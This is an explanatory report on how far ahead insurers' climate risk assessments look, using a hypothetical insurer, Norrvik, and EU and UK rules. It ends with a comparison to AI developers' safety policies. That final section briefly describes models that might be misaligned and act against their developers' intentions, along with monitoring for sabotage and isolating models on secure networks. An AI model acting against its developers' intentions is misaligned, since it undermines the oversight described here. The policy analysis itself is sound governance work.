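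An insurer's investments can also lose value early, as in Carney's example of the utility bond. Suppose Norrvik's office building will earn €4 million a year in rent for thirty years. Discounted at 5%, the rent is worth about €61 million. If the government announces that nobody may rent out such buildings after year 15, the value falls to about €42 million. Norrvik loses almost a third of its investment at once, although the rent won't stop for another 15 years. Raising home premiums next January would not undo that loss.

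Norrvik also cannot reprice the pensions it has already sold. The Bank of England noted in a report on climate change and insurers that insurance regulation has to take a relatively long view. In *Capturing cash non-additivity and horizon risk via BSDEs and generalized shortfall*, Di Nunno and Rosazza Gianin (2026) use "horizon risk" to describe judging a short-term investment with a measure designed for long-term ones, or the reverse. They consider it especially serious for pensions and health insurance.

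Repricing is harder than it sounds, even for home insurance. An insurer may avoid raising a premium to keep the customer, and its own costs depend partly on what reinsurers charge. After a disaster, many insurers want more reinsurance just as reinsurers, having lost money, raise their prices. The Bank of England cautions insurers about assuming they can buy reinsurance at a given price, because others may try to buy it too. A defence that takes Norrvik one year when it acts alone could take much longer when every insurer on the coast needs it.

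Premiums also tend to jump after a disaster instead of rising smoothly. Before the 2002 floods, German insurers based their premiums on a maximum flood loss of €2.5 billion. The floods caused €11.6 billion in economic losses. Insurers then raised their assumption to between €11 billion and €15 billion, increased premiums by up to 60% in high-risk parts of Saxony, and reduced cover in the most exposed areas.

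Insurers don't always withdraw from a region after a disaster. More Germans had flood insurance in the years after 2002, partly because of better prevention and better flood data. EIOPA asked insurers' associations to examine a 2013 flood in Germany, a 2014 flood in Sweden and a 2017 forest fire in Portugal. Insurers did not raise their prices or stop offering cover in the affected region after any of these events. The associations chose these three cases, however, so they may not be typical.

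Future premiums could rise much further. EIOPA cites a 2020 study by Tesselaar and colleagues which projects that average flood premiums in the EU will be about 3.5 times as high by 2080 with moderate emissions and 4.5 times with very high emissions. The share of households in high-risk areas that can't afford flood insurance would rise from 23% in 2020 to 36% or 41%. An older study by the Association of British Insurers estimates a much smaller increase of about 21% in the inland-flood part of British premiums with four degrees of warming. The studies cover different places and use different methods, so neither settles how fast prices will rise. But if the higher estimates are right, Norrvik could charge the correct price every January and still lose much of its coastal business, because customers could no longer pay.

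Those customers suffer most if an insurer protects itself by leaving. In California, nearly 350,000 rural homeowners lost their wildfire insurance between 2015 and 2018 and had to find replacement cover at much higher prices. In Australia, an insurer with a large share of the regional market temporarily stopped covering two towns in 2012 after three floods in two years, and residents had few other insurers to turn to. In Europe, insurance covered only about 35% of losses from extreme weather and other climate-related events when EIOPA wrote its report.

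A homeowner usually needs much longer to respond to a risk than an insurer does. Norrvik can drop a policy at the next renewal, but a family with a twenty-five-year mortgage can't move its house, and a town may need decades to build flood defences. If the insurer looks only two years ahead, the family may get no warning until the insurer sharply raises the premium or withdraws cover. The repricing argument therefore holds for Norrvik's solvency in home insurance, but it is a poor reason for a supervisor to ignore the later decades.

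## How did insurers extend their assessments to decades?

From 2019 onwards, supervisors pressed insurers to carry out a rougher assessment of the later decades alongside the usual projections in the ORSA. They did not ask insurers to extend their business plans to thirty years.

### The European rules

EIOPA gave its first advice on the subject on 30 September 2019, at the European Commission's request. The one-year Solvency Capital Requirement can't fully capture climate risk, so EIOPA recommended that insurers look beyond one year in their ORSAs, governance and risk management. It added that climate scenarios still needed a consistent set of figures. EIOPA then consulted on a draft opinion (EIOPA, 2020) and published the final version in April 2021.

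In the 2021 opinion, EIOPA set out what national supervisors should expect of insurers. It noted that time horizons for climate change tend to be much longer than those insurers use. As examples, it gave the next 5 to 10 years for the short term, 30 years for the mid term, and 80 years, to about the end of the century, for the long term. An ORSA that stopped after three to five years therefore ended before the climate "short term" was over. EIOPA's expectation was looser than these examples, saying that a horizon in the order of decades "may be appropriate".

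An insurer with material climate risks should test them against at least two long-term scenarios, one in which warming stays below two degrees, and preferably no higher than 1.5, and one in which it exceeds two degrees. Norrvik would probably lose more on its office building in the cooler scenario, because governments would have to act quickly to limit warming, and more on its home insurance in the hotter one.

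An insurer that considers its climate risks immaterial has to explain why. EIOPA warned firms not to conclude this too early just because they have reinsurance now. It also told supervisors to look at places that are safe today, since rising sea levels may flood them later.

EIOPA's opinion is not legally binding, and EIOPA described it as only confirming and clarifying what Solvency II already required. The 2025 amendments to the directive go further, adding Article 45a, which requires every insurer to assess from 30 January 2027 whether it has a material exposure to climate change. An insurer with such exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below two degrees and one with warming "significantly higher" than that. It must analyse how each would affect its business at least every three years, and more often if its risks call for it. It must also review the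 scenarios at least every three years, taking into account how well its earlier tools worked.

The text in the Official Journal of the European Union does not define "long-term". Another amended article requires insurers to consider the short, medium and long term when they assess sustainability risks, but doesn't specify any years. The recitals mention risks that develop over a longer period than the one used for the Solvency Capital Requirement, which is only one year. On the wording alone, an insurer that looked ahead to 2042 and one that looked ahead to 2100 could both claim to comply. A national supervisor could object to the shorter horizon by citing the 2021 opinion, in which 2042 falls well short of even the mid term.

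The unspecified horizon matters more than the three-year interval between assessments. Under the timing condition in the previous section, an insurer that looks 30 years ahead every three years has enough warning for any defence that takes up to 27 years, compared with seven years if it looks only ten years ahead. Assessing yearly would add two years of warning in either case, whereas extending the horizon from ten years to 30 adds 20.

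More detailed rules might have filled the gap. The directive instructed EIOPA to draft technical standards by 29 January 2026, including minimum standards and reference methods for managing sustainability risks. EIOPA consulted on a draft in its *Consultation Paper on Regulatory Technical Standards on management of sustainability risks* (2024). When asked in August 2026 where the overdue standards were, EIOPA (2026) answered that it had not published a final report because the Commission had "deprioritised" the standards.

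### The PRA's statement of December 2025

British insurers follow the climate risk expectations of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA first set these in 2019 and replaced them on 3 December 2025 with *SS5/25*, originally numbered SS4/25.

The PRA wants insurers to choose a time horizon that suits each decision. According to *Forward-looking, strategic and ambitious* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, insurers should run a separate exercise for each objective, with suitable scenarios, time horizon, frequency and balance-sheet assumptions. If Norrvik were British, it might run one exercise every year to decide how much reinsurance to buy, and another every few years to decide whether to stay on the coast. The reinsurance exercise could use next year's houses and weather, but the coastal one would need a guess at how many houses Norrvik will insure in the 2050s.

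The statement took effect on the day the PRA published it, but firms had six months to compare their practice with the new expectations and plan how to close the gaps. In *PS25/25* (2025), its reply to the 59 consultation responses, the PRA says that supervisors would not ask for evidence of this work until the six months ended in June 2026.

### Four ways to look further ahead

Suppose Norrvik pays €50 million a year in claims on its home policies, and climate change increases those claims by 2% a year. After five years they are 10% higher, at about €55 million. Norrvik could cover this by raising premiums slightly each January, and its five-year ORSA would show nothing alarming. After 30 years the claims are 81% higher, at about €91 million. Norrvik can include the later years in its assessment in at least four ways.

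Norrvik leaves its five-year ORSA projections as they are and, every three years, runs a separate exercise that projects its home business to 2056. For the climate, it can use existing scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, which published its first set of eight in 2020. They run to 2100. Some describe an orderly move to a low-carbon economy, some a late and disorderly one, and some a "hot house" world that warms by more than three degrees.

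The projection has to include policies that Norrvik hasn't sold yet. All its present home policies expire within a year, so a projection limited to them would show no home claims in 2056. EIOPA considers new business important for this reason, although almost none of the ORSAs it surveyed for the opinion had included it. EIOPA does not want detailed forecasts of every item, so Norrvik can use simple extrapolation for parts of the business that the climate hardly affects.

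If premiums rise in line with claims, a family that pays €1,000 a year now will pay about €1,810 in 30 years, before inflation. If its income grows by 1% a year, the share of its income that goes to insurance will rise by about a third. The board can then discuss whether families on the coast would still buy the policy, and whether the insurer should be adding coastal customers now.

Projecting the whole balance sheet, investments and liabilities together, takes more work but can expose plans that conflict. Norrvik might respond to floods by leaving the coast, and to stricter energy rules by renovating its office building with the profits from its coastal policies. Each plan looks affordable on its own, but leaving the coast would end the profits meant to pay for the renovation. EIOPA gives this kind of conflict as a reason to project the full balance sheet.

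The drawback is that Norrvik has to make many assumptions about interest rates, house building, prices and government policy over three decades, and an error in any of them affects the result.

**A future climate applied to today's balance sheet.** Norrvik can avoid most of those assumptions by asking what would happen if the weather of 2056 arrived next year. It keeps its current customers, premiums and investments and changes only the claims. Claims come to €91 million, but premiums were set to cover claims of €50 million, so Norrvik loses about €41 million. It holds €80 million more than its Solvency Capital Requirement, so it could absorb one such year, but a second would use up the rest of the surplus.

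EIOPA accepts this simplification, and the PRA allowed it in the exploratory climate part of its 2019 stress test of insurers. One firm in EIOPA's survey made a similar calculation for a very high-emissions scenario, raising its estimated losses by 38% for river and other flooding and by 82% for flooding from the sea.

A board can easily grasp the result because it can compare the loss with the capital the firm has today. But the method applies a future climate to today's business, which will have changed by then. It exaggerates the loss by assuming that Norrvik doesn't raise its premiums for 30 years. It can also understate the loss, because there will be more to damage. The Swedish river-flood estimate in the first section, €780 million a year at two degrees, assumed today's economy. With the economy of 2050, the study's estimate is €1,068 million. Scaled up in proportion, Norrvik's own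 flood claims would be €23 million a year instead of €17 million.

**Markets can price in a distant change now.** Norrvik's office building in the previous section lost value long before the rent stopped, and Norrvik's other investments can too. Suppose Norrvik also owns a stake in a gas pipeline that pays €10 million a year for 30 years. Discounted at 5%, the stake is worth €154 million. If investors come to expect the payments to stop after year 15, its value immediately falls by €50 million to €104 million.

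Solvency II values investments at market prices, so Norrvik's own funds fall from €200 million to €150 million even if it never sells the stake. If its capital requirement stays at €120 million, its surplus shrinks from €80 million to €30 million.

If investors came to think there was an even chance that the payments would stop after year 15, the stake would be worth about €129 million. Norrvik would lose €25 million because of an event that might never occur.

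More generally, the PRA says the financial loss may appear within one to five years even though the scenario behind it spans several decades. A short-term scenario may therefore need to include a long-term one. Norrvik would first describe the energy system up to 2056, then choose a year in its business plan when investors start to believe that description, and revalue its investments in that year. If it chose the end of year two, the loss would be €55 million instead of €50 million, because the missing payments would be two years closer.

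This is probably the most useful of the four methods for Norrvik's investments, since it turns a remote event into a number that fits in an ordinary ORSA. Its main weakness is that nobody can say when investors will change their minds. They may have partly done so already, in which case the price of the pipeline reflects some of the risk and the remaining fall is smaller. If an insurer believes that market prices understate climate risk, the PRA allows it to reflect this in its ORSA and its Solvency Capital Requirement.

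The method is much less useful for home insurance. Norrvik's policies last a year and nobody trades them, so a worse outlook for the 2050s does not lower their value today.

Norrvik's managers can also write **a narrative with few numbers**, a few pages long, about how the coast might change. For example, two floods hit the same towns within three years in the 2040s. The region spends its money on repairs and postpones a new sea wall. Reinsurance doubles in price, and small local insurers that can't afford it leave the market. Norrvik takes on their customers and reports its best sales in a decade. Then banks stop lending on the most exposed streets, families who can sell move away, and Norrvik is left insuring houses that nobody wants to buy.

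A trend of 2% a year would not show the most dangerous part of this story, which is that Norrvik grows fastest just before the trouble starts. The board can discuss what it would do at that point and which warning signs to watch for. For instance, it might decide to stop accepting new coastal customers if the region delays the sea wall or the price of reinsurance rises by half in one year.

EIOPA lets insurers with no experience of long-term scenarios start with a largely qualitative approach. The PRA considers that narratives can be as valuable as calculations. It changed "sophisticated" scenarios in its draft to "mathematically sophisticated" so that firms would not think narrative scenarios were inferior.

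A narrative can't show whether €80 million of surplus is enough, and it is easy to write one that is too vague to be useful. Many of the ORSAs in EIOPA's survey described climate change only in generic terms. Norrvik's narrative is worth writing only if it names particular towns and leads to a decision the board could take.

### How reliable is a number for 2056?

Insurers accepted early on that they should think about the distant future, but they objected to supervisors telling them how. In *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements*, Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, agreed that managing climate risk in a forward-looking way is important. But it wanted each insurer to decide whether to include forward-looking climate analysis in its own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), and to do so only if it faced material climate risks. In *Consultation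 on draft supervisory opinion* (2021), AMICE, the association of mutual insurers and cooperatives, accepted that common scenarios might be useful for examining the whole industry, but insisted that an insurer's own assessment should use scenarios specific to that insurer.

The industry also argued that numerical scenarios are unreliable beyond about ten years and of little use to a board. This is a serious objection. Norrvik's actuaries, for example, assume that home claims will grow by 2% a year, but they could easily be wrong by a percentage point.

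| Yearly growth in claims | Increase after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 81% |
| 3% | 16% | 34% | 143% |

After five years the highest and lowest estimates are 11 percentage points apart. After 30 years they are 108 points apart, and Norrvik's yearly claims could be anywhere from €67 million to €121 million. The true range is wider, because growth won't be steady and Norrvik doesn't know how many houses it will insure. EIOPA acknowledged that uncertainty grows with the horizon. Future losses depend on population, the economy, technology and government policy, and it is also uncertain exactly how these will affect the climate and the damage it causes.

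A board would be wrong to treat €91 million as a forecast, but it can use the table to estimate when something important would change. Suppose many coastal customers would cancel their policies once premiums had risen by a third. If premiums follow claims, they would reach that level in about year 10 if claims grow by 3% a year, year 15 at 2%, and year 29 at 1%. All three dates fall after the five-year plan ends but within 30 years, so Norrvik has a reason not to buy thirty-year investments that depend on coastal house prices, whichever growth rate is right. It has much less reason to leave the coast this year, because it could leave within three years of deciding to.

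EIOPA defended the long horizon in roughly this way. It treats a long-term scenario as a "what if" exercise that tests a strategy, whereas short-term projections have to show whether the insurer holds enough capital. Much larger errors are acceptable in a test of strategy. The industry's objection is a good argument against using a single thirty-year figure to set capital or prices, but neither EIOPA nor the PRA asked for that. The PRA confirmed that it does not require insurers to hold separate capital for climate risk.

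In 2021 EIOPA told national authorities to expect less precise projections in insurers' long-term work than in the short-term part of the ORSA. Insurers with no new material exposures did not have to update their long-term scenarios every year, since such scenarios depend little on recent events. They could design their own scenarios or adapt public ones, and could choose a different pair of temperatures if that suited their risks better. But EIOPA expected insurers to move beyond narratives alone by systematically improving the scope and sophistication of their calculations as they gained experience.

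It also wanted some standardisation over time, so the argument over who controls the ORSA continued. When EIOPA later proposed practical guidance, Insurance Europe welcomed it but worried that supervisors would demand a justification from any firm that did things differently. Its *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA's climate change ORSA guidance* (2022) warned that the guidance could become a "de facto standard".

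By 2024 the federation sounded more favourable. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, had consulted on a draft paper about climate scenarios. In IAIS's *Consultation comments received on scenario analysis* (2024), Insurance Europe supported the draft overall and said that robust short, medium and long-term analysis should help firms understand their exposure and choose better strategies. It still asked supervisors to keep the work proportionate and focus on material risks. Its support doesn't mean that insurers had come to trust thirty-year numbers, because a long-term analysis can be mostly qualitative.

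The PRA conceded more than EIOPA had. It agreed with firms that longer-term analysis should rely more on narrative and less on precise quantification, and added a paragraph to its statement saying so. For remote risks, it lets firms vary a few key assumptions and see how the result changes, as in the table above, instead of running the more demanding reverse stress test. It also dropped its demand that firms quantify the uncertainty in their data, and now asks them only to understand it.

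EU lawmakers gave small insurers a larger concession. Under Article 45a, an insurer that qualifies as small and non-complex must assess whether climate change is a material risk, but does not have to specify any scenarios even if it is. The PRA instead considers that a firm's exposure depends heavily on its business model and on where its risks are concentrated. A small British firm with a material risk therefore has to respond to it as it would to any other risk of that importance, though it may use simpler tools. The British approach makes more sense for a local insurer whose customers all live in a few coastal towns, because such a firm may be simple to run but more exposed than Norrvik, which also has customers inland.

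The PRA kept its position on time horizons for insurers. Some had complained that climate scenarios cover much longer periods than underwriting decisions do, and that the results did not help with near-term decisions. The PRA replied that, under its existing guidance, it expects insurers to consider risks that may appear after the business plan ends, because those risks can still affect what a firm should do now. It was more lenient with banks, which may use their standard timeframes for climate scenarios when they assess capital and liquidity, and look further ahead where this helps with strategy.

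## Did longer assessments change what insurers do?

Larger European insurers now write much more about climate change in their ORSAs than before EIOPA's 2021 opinion. There is far less evidence that looking decades ahead has changed their decisions. Most of the recent changes in prices and cover have other explanations, mainly recent losses and the amount of capital available to reinsurers.

### What ORSAs contained before the opinion

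For an annex to the opinion, EIOPA asked national supervisors in thirty countries what insurers had written about climate scenarios in their ORSAs. The supervisors reviewed the ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. At most 13% of these insurers referred to climate scenarios, and the true share was probably lower because many supervisors also counted insurers that discussed climate change without working through a scenario.

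Of the climate risk analyses that supervisors found, 58% were purely descriptive. Most of the numerical ones covered one to five years or gave no period. One insurer assumed that more frequent windstorms would raise its claims, relative to premiums, by 30% in the first year and 10% in the second. At Norrvik, that would raise home claims from €50 million to €65 million in the first year. This usefully tests whether the company could survive a bad winter, but the test would look much the same in a stable climate. EIOPA found such analyses hard to tell apart from the storm tests that insurers ran anyway.

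One insurer estimated how its investments would perform from 2018 to 2033 with warming of 1.5, 2 and 3 degrees. It drew on work with the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative for shares and bonds, and used its own model for property. Fifteen years is half of EIOPA's climate "mid term" but three times as long as Norrvik's business plan.

Another insurer's scenario ran for eight years but assumed only that yearly claims would gradually rise to their average for 2016 to 2018, when severe floods had made them unusually high. It left out the possibility that later years would be worse.

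Insurers told their supervisors that they had not done more because they lacked data, too many uncertain factors affected the result, and climate change lay beyond the usual horizon of three to five years. The last reason is circular, because insurers had chosen that horizon themselves.

### What EIOPA found in 2024

EIOPA looked again in 2024 and published the results in July 2025. According to its *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise* (2025), most of the insurers it examined now include climate scenarios in their ORSAs and consider both physical and transition risks. Many quantify the effects, and a growing number link the results to "defined management actions", steps the firm says it will take.

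Many insurers still struggle to look past the usual ORSA horizon. EIOPA attributes this to gaps in the data, uncertain models and a poor fit with business planning. Norrvik's five-year plan, for instance, sets a sales target for each region and makes a manager responsible for meeting it. No one at the company has a target for 2056, so a loss in that year has no obvious place in the plan. In a 2025 survey of European life insurers by the consultancy Milliman, choosing a suitable time horizon ranked close behind models and data among the main difficulties.

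EIOPA also found that insurers in countries with similar exposure to climate risk reached different conclusions about whether the risk was material. It suspects that insurers use different thresholds and methods, or that some are more ambitious than others. An insurer can therefore still avoid a long-term analysis by deciding early on that climate change hardly affects it.

The shares of insurers using scenarios, 13% in the earlier survey and more than half in the later exercise, are not directly comparable because the later exercise consisted mainly of large firms, which have more staff and data for this work. It covered about 85% of the market but only 26% of insurers. The earlier survey covered a similar share of the market but included many more small firms, and it counted every firm equally.

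The later exercise covered larger firms, which could explain part of the apparent increase. In the first survey, 13% of 1,682 insurers, or about 219, used scenarios. If the total number of insurers stayed the same, the later exercise covered about 580. If all 219 were among those 580, and no insurer outside the first survey used scenarios, the share among these larger firms was already about 38% before the opinion. An increase from 38% to "most" is still progress, but much less than an increase from 13%. EIOPA's statement gives no exact figure, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. It also gives little information about the remaining 74% of insurers, which hold about 15% of the market.

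The opinion may not have caused all of the increase either. Since 2022, binding EU rules have required insurers to include sustainability risks in their governance and risk management.

### Why a scenario is not a decision

Suppose Norrvik's next ORSA contains a thirty-year scenario in which home claims rise by 81%, and the company's planned management action is to raise coastal premiums as claims increase. EIOPA could count this as a scenario linked to an action, but Norrvik would have raised its premiums anyway. The scenario would have changed a decision if, for example, it had led the board to cancel its plan to sell more coastal policies even though the five-year forecast showed a profit.

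Outsiders can rarely check this, because ORSAs are confidential. Supervisors can ask insurers about their plans, as the French banking and insurance supervisor (ACPR) did in a climate exercise with horizons of 2027 and 2050. Fifteen groups holding 90% of French insurers' total assets took part. The long-term part let insurers adapt their business over time, and was intended more to examine their strategies than their solvency (ACPR, 2024). An insurer's plan for 2050 is more informative than a loss estimate, but the insurer doesn't have to follow it.

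Some boards may not get the information they need to act. In March 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland reported on how insurers govern climate risk. It found that firms need to improve their climate risk indicators and report on them regularly to the board, according to William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026). If Norrvik's board wanted to stop coastal sales once reinsurance became too expensive, someone would have to tell it when the price had reached that point.

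### Prices and reserves

The most detailed evidence of changed decisions comes from France. ACPR's *Revue de la sinistralité climatique sur un panel représentatif d'assureurs non-vie* (2026) examined nine insurers that together collect half of French premiums for motor and property insurance. All nine reported that climate change was or might be increasing their claims, and between 2021 and 2024 they had changed how they set prices and provisions.

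Insurers had started to locate buildings more precisely and vary their prices more by location. One method divides the country into squares of 30 by 30 metres. For floods, some insurers measure how far a house is from the nearest river and how high above it. Neighbours who once paid the same premium might now pay different ones because one house is lower than the other.

Some insurers also shortened the record of past claims they use to estimate future ones, which helps their estimates keep up with rising risk. Others adjusted their records for exceptional years such as 2022 and 2023, and the ACPR warns them to justify this carefully. If such years are becoming normal, an insurer that treats them as exceptions will set aside too little money for claims.

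Of the French practices, the "climate budget" comes closest to connecting yearly pricing with long-term analysis. The insurer estimates what weather damage will cost for a group of policies and compares the estimate with actual claims. If Norrvik budgeted €8 million for coastal storms and paid €12 million, it might raise premiums at the next renewal and discuss in its ORSA whether to keep insuring the coast. The ACPR says this helps firms connect everyday management with long-term strategy. But the budget prompts action only when claims exceed it, so the insurer still reacts to losses that have already happened.

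All nine insurers also monitor their exposure in high-risk areas and try not to hold a larger share of the market there than elsewhere. For example, a firm with 10% of the national market would avoid having 15% in a town that often floods. This precaution limits the firm's losses if a flood occurs, but it requires only a map of today's risks.

American data show more directly how insurers respond to a bad year. An analysis in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, used US Treasury data on home insurance by postal area from 2018 to 2022. It focused on the eastern United States because the records of wildfire damage had large gaps. When claims in an area exceeded premiums, average premiums there were 6.2% higher the next year, and the effect then faded. The share of policies that insurers declined to renew rose by 1.7 percentage points in the first year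 after the loss and was still 1.1 points higher in the second.

The premium increase faded quickly, which suggests that insurers were mostly reacting to the bad year. If the losses had convinced them that the area had become permanently more dangerous, premiums should have stayed higher. The study covers only five years and didn't examine insurers' internal forecasts, so it can't rule out that some insurers were also considering the longer trend.

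Over a longer period, American insurers began to charge more for risk. Keys and Mulder (2024) compare premiums in areas with different levels of disaster risk. One standard deviation of extra risk, a typical difference between areas, added $220 to the yearly premium in 2017 and $615 by 2024. That increase accounts for 20% of the growth in premiums over the period, and higher construction costs account for 35%. They use the price of reinsurance to explain why insurers began charging more for the same risk.

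That price has since fallen sharply. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter keeps an index of what insurers worldwide pay for cover against property catastrophes. The broker's *July 1, 2026 reinsurance renewals* (2026) reports that the index fell about 16% in 2026, and cites low losses and abundant capital as reasons. Artemis' *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index* calls this the steepest yearly drop since the late 1990s. The index is now 23% below its 2024 peak but still almost 32% above its 2017 low.

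Long-term analysis can't explain the 16% fall in reinsurance prices, because the climate outlook did not improve that much in a year. Recent losses explain only part of it. The credit rating agency KBRA notes that prices fell even though natural catastrophes cost insurers worldwide well over $100 billion in 2025. Reinsurers avoided much of that cost because their contracts now start to pay only after larger losses, and their profits left them with more capital to use. For Norrvik, cheaper reinsurance makes coastal policies more profitable in next year's budget, even if its thirty-year scenario implies that it should sell fewer of them.

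### Withdrawal

Reinsurers may have shown more foresight in California. *Insurance Supervision under Climate Change* (2025) cites an estimate by analysts at the bank Citi that reinsurers bore less than 3% of insured losses from the state's wildfires in early 2025, because they had reduced their exposure in the preceding years. But they did so after the disastrous fires of 2017 and 2018, so they may have learned from earlier losses. Their retreat left homeowners and the insurers who sold them policies to bear most of the damage.

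Regulation can also drive insurers out. California limits premium increases, and researchers at UC San Diego point out that a firm may leave a risky area rather than sell insurance there at a loss. An insurer's departure is therefore poor evidence that it has studied the risks of the 2050s. Withdrawal is also spreading beyond Florida and California, the states people had mostly associated with it. Sellers (2026) reports in *Utah overtakes California and Florida as insurers pull back from homeowners fastest* that Utah has become the centre of the retreat.

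Some senior professionals at British and European insurers, reinsurers and brokers say their firms already foresee the danger and have decided to deal with it one year at a time. In their memo, Inside Track x (Re)Insurance's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), they write that the industry's models show catastrophic damage to many of today's customers if current emissions trends continue. Yet they say climate risk barely makes the top three issues in board meetings, because firms are confident that they can raise prices, then restrict cover, and finally withdraw. The memo says this has already begun.

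Its most worrying claim is that some firms have asked their modellers and actuaries to "manage down the numbers" to avoid causing alarm and keep deals going. Extending the assessment to 2056 would achieve little in such a firm, because the board would see understated figures.

The memo is testimony from people who are unhappy with their industry, and they don't say how common such pressure is. Rudgard and Naik (2026), in *Europe's Insurers Cut Coverage of Weather Losses, Report Says*, report that it had two dozen contributors. They also quote the Association of British Insurers as replying that the industry invests "significantly" in understanding its risks, including through scenario analysis. Both accounts can be true, since a firm can pay for good scenarios and still make its decisions at the yearly renewal. Rudgard and Naik cite a post making this point by Anthony Hobley, until recently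 a senior climate specialist at the insurance broker Howden, who thinks insurers have the best view of future physical risk but use their pricing skill only "twelve months at a time".

French insurers have been slower to leave. The ACPR found that very few of the nine had excluded products or high-risk areas in mainland France. The country's state-backed scheme for natural catastrophes is probably one reason, because it limits private insurers' losses.

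### Investments and capital

Long-term analysis should matter most for investments, which an insurer can't reprice each January. Many insurers decided to avoid coal before supervisors pushed for longer assessments. In EIOPA's first survey, many reported policies that often ruled out coal-related investments and customers, but the descriptive analyses in the same ORSAs did not explicitly assess the firm's exposure to transition risk. Concern for their reputation may have been enough to make insurers avoid coal, since they could see that it was unpopular without analysing a scenario for 2050.

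Capital has probably changed least, since supervisors don't require insurers to hold more of it for long-term scenarios. EIOPA's 2025 statement says that climate risks still play only a limited role in strategy and capital planning in parts of the market. It gives no example of an insurer that raised capital because of a long-term scenario.

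## How far ahead do AI developers' risk assessments look?

An insurer typically writes one Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) a year and looks three to five years ahead. The leading AI developers assess their models more often, but most of their conclusions are about existing models. Each developer has a written policy on severe risks, and since 2025 lawmakers and officials have added further duties. These rules set out fairly clearly how often developers should review their assessments, but give much less detail on how far ahead they should look.

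### Anthropic's calendar

The most precise timetable is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model the public can use and any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, either because it might automate research or because it might be misaligned, meaning roughly that it acts against its developers' intentions.

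If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model sooner. If the riskier model is internal, the company has 30 days to publish the analysis after recognising the risk.

News of other changes can take longer to reach the public. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after a report's coverage date, it could publish that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so outsiders might not read about the change for seven months.

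Anthropic's policy sets no explicit horizon for its risk assessments, but the company wants each report to stay "applicable over several months". Every report must also include a "Looking forward" section, in which the company has to outline how it will keep monitoring and reducing the risks but doesn't have to predict what its next models will be able to do.

An earlier version of the policy made a stronger allowance for the next model. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic was supposed to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to design the tests to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level. The effective compute of a model that just avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and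 still be below that level.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of future capabilities, because the science of testing was too immature to predict a suitable buffer confidently. The 2026 policy calls for plans, so the duty to look ahead has loosened over three years.

The original policy also required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it finished one round three days late and that the delay improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Shortening the review interval too far therefore makes each review worse.

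### A roadmap that ends in July 2027

Anthropic looks further ahead in its Frontier Safety Roadmap than it has to in its Risk Reports. The roadmap lists dated goals for the company's own safety work (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic updated the list on 19 October 2026, the nearest deadline was 15 December 2026 and the furthest was 1 July 2027, a little over eight months away. By 1 January 2027, for example, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explanation of the policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that these goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

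In the roadmap, Anthropic also considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its deadline for a broad security upgrade is 1 July 2027. If its systems reached that level on 1 February, the upgrade could come five months later.

Some defences take even longer. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated computer networks within the next one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might be developed. Under the timing condition used earlier for slow threats, a company must look at least as far ahead as its lead time plus the interval between its reviews. That is 15 months for a one-year lead time with reviews every three months, and 30 months for a two-year lead time with reviews every six months,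 both longer than the roadmap's eight months.

By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its lead time may therefore be shorter than it thought in May, although it had focused mostly on measuring the loss of productivity and had not built physical security to match.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

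OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no comparable schedule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which new abilities could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI assesses each frontier model it plans to release. It also assesses AI agents for internal use only if they are a substantial advance, and reassesses a model if a significant change in how people use it makes the earlier assessment out of date. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework, last updated in April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach.

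This method suits a company that releases models often, because each release brings a new assessment. It works less well if circumstances change after a model is released. For example, criminals might learn to combine an old model with better tools, and no scheduled review would require OpenAI to reassess the model.

OpenAI also selects its risks partly by speed. A harm can belong to one of the three areas only if people would feel it immediately or could not repair it. This excludes damage that builds slowly and remains reversible for a long time, such as a decline in people's skills as they rely more on AI.

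Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company sets an alert level below each threshold and regularly tests its strongest models to see whether they are approaching the threshold. The alert level works as a rough forecast because it allows for progress before the next test. In the framework's first version, from 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training on a finished model. The third version, from September 2025, requires a review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level or makes large-scale internal use of one that can automate AI research.

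| Policy | What starts an assessment | What the conclusion covers | How often the developer renews it | Must it forecast future models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The calendar, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | Models in use on the coverage date, for "several months" | Every 3 to 6 months | No, but it must outline plans for monitoring and reducing risks |
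| OpenAI, version 2 | A planned release, a major internal agent, or a significant change in use | The model as OpenAI plans to use it | With each new model or significant change | No dated forecast |
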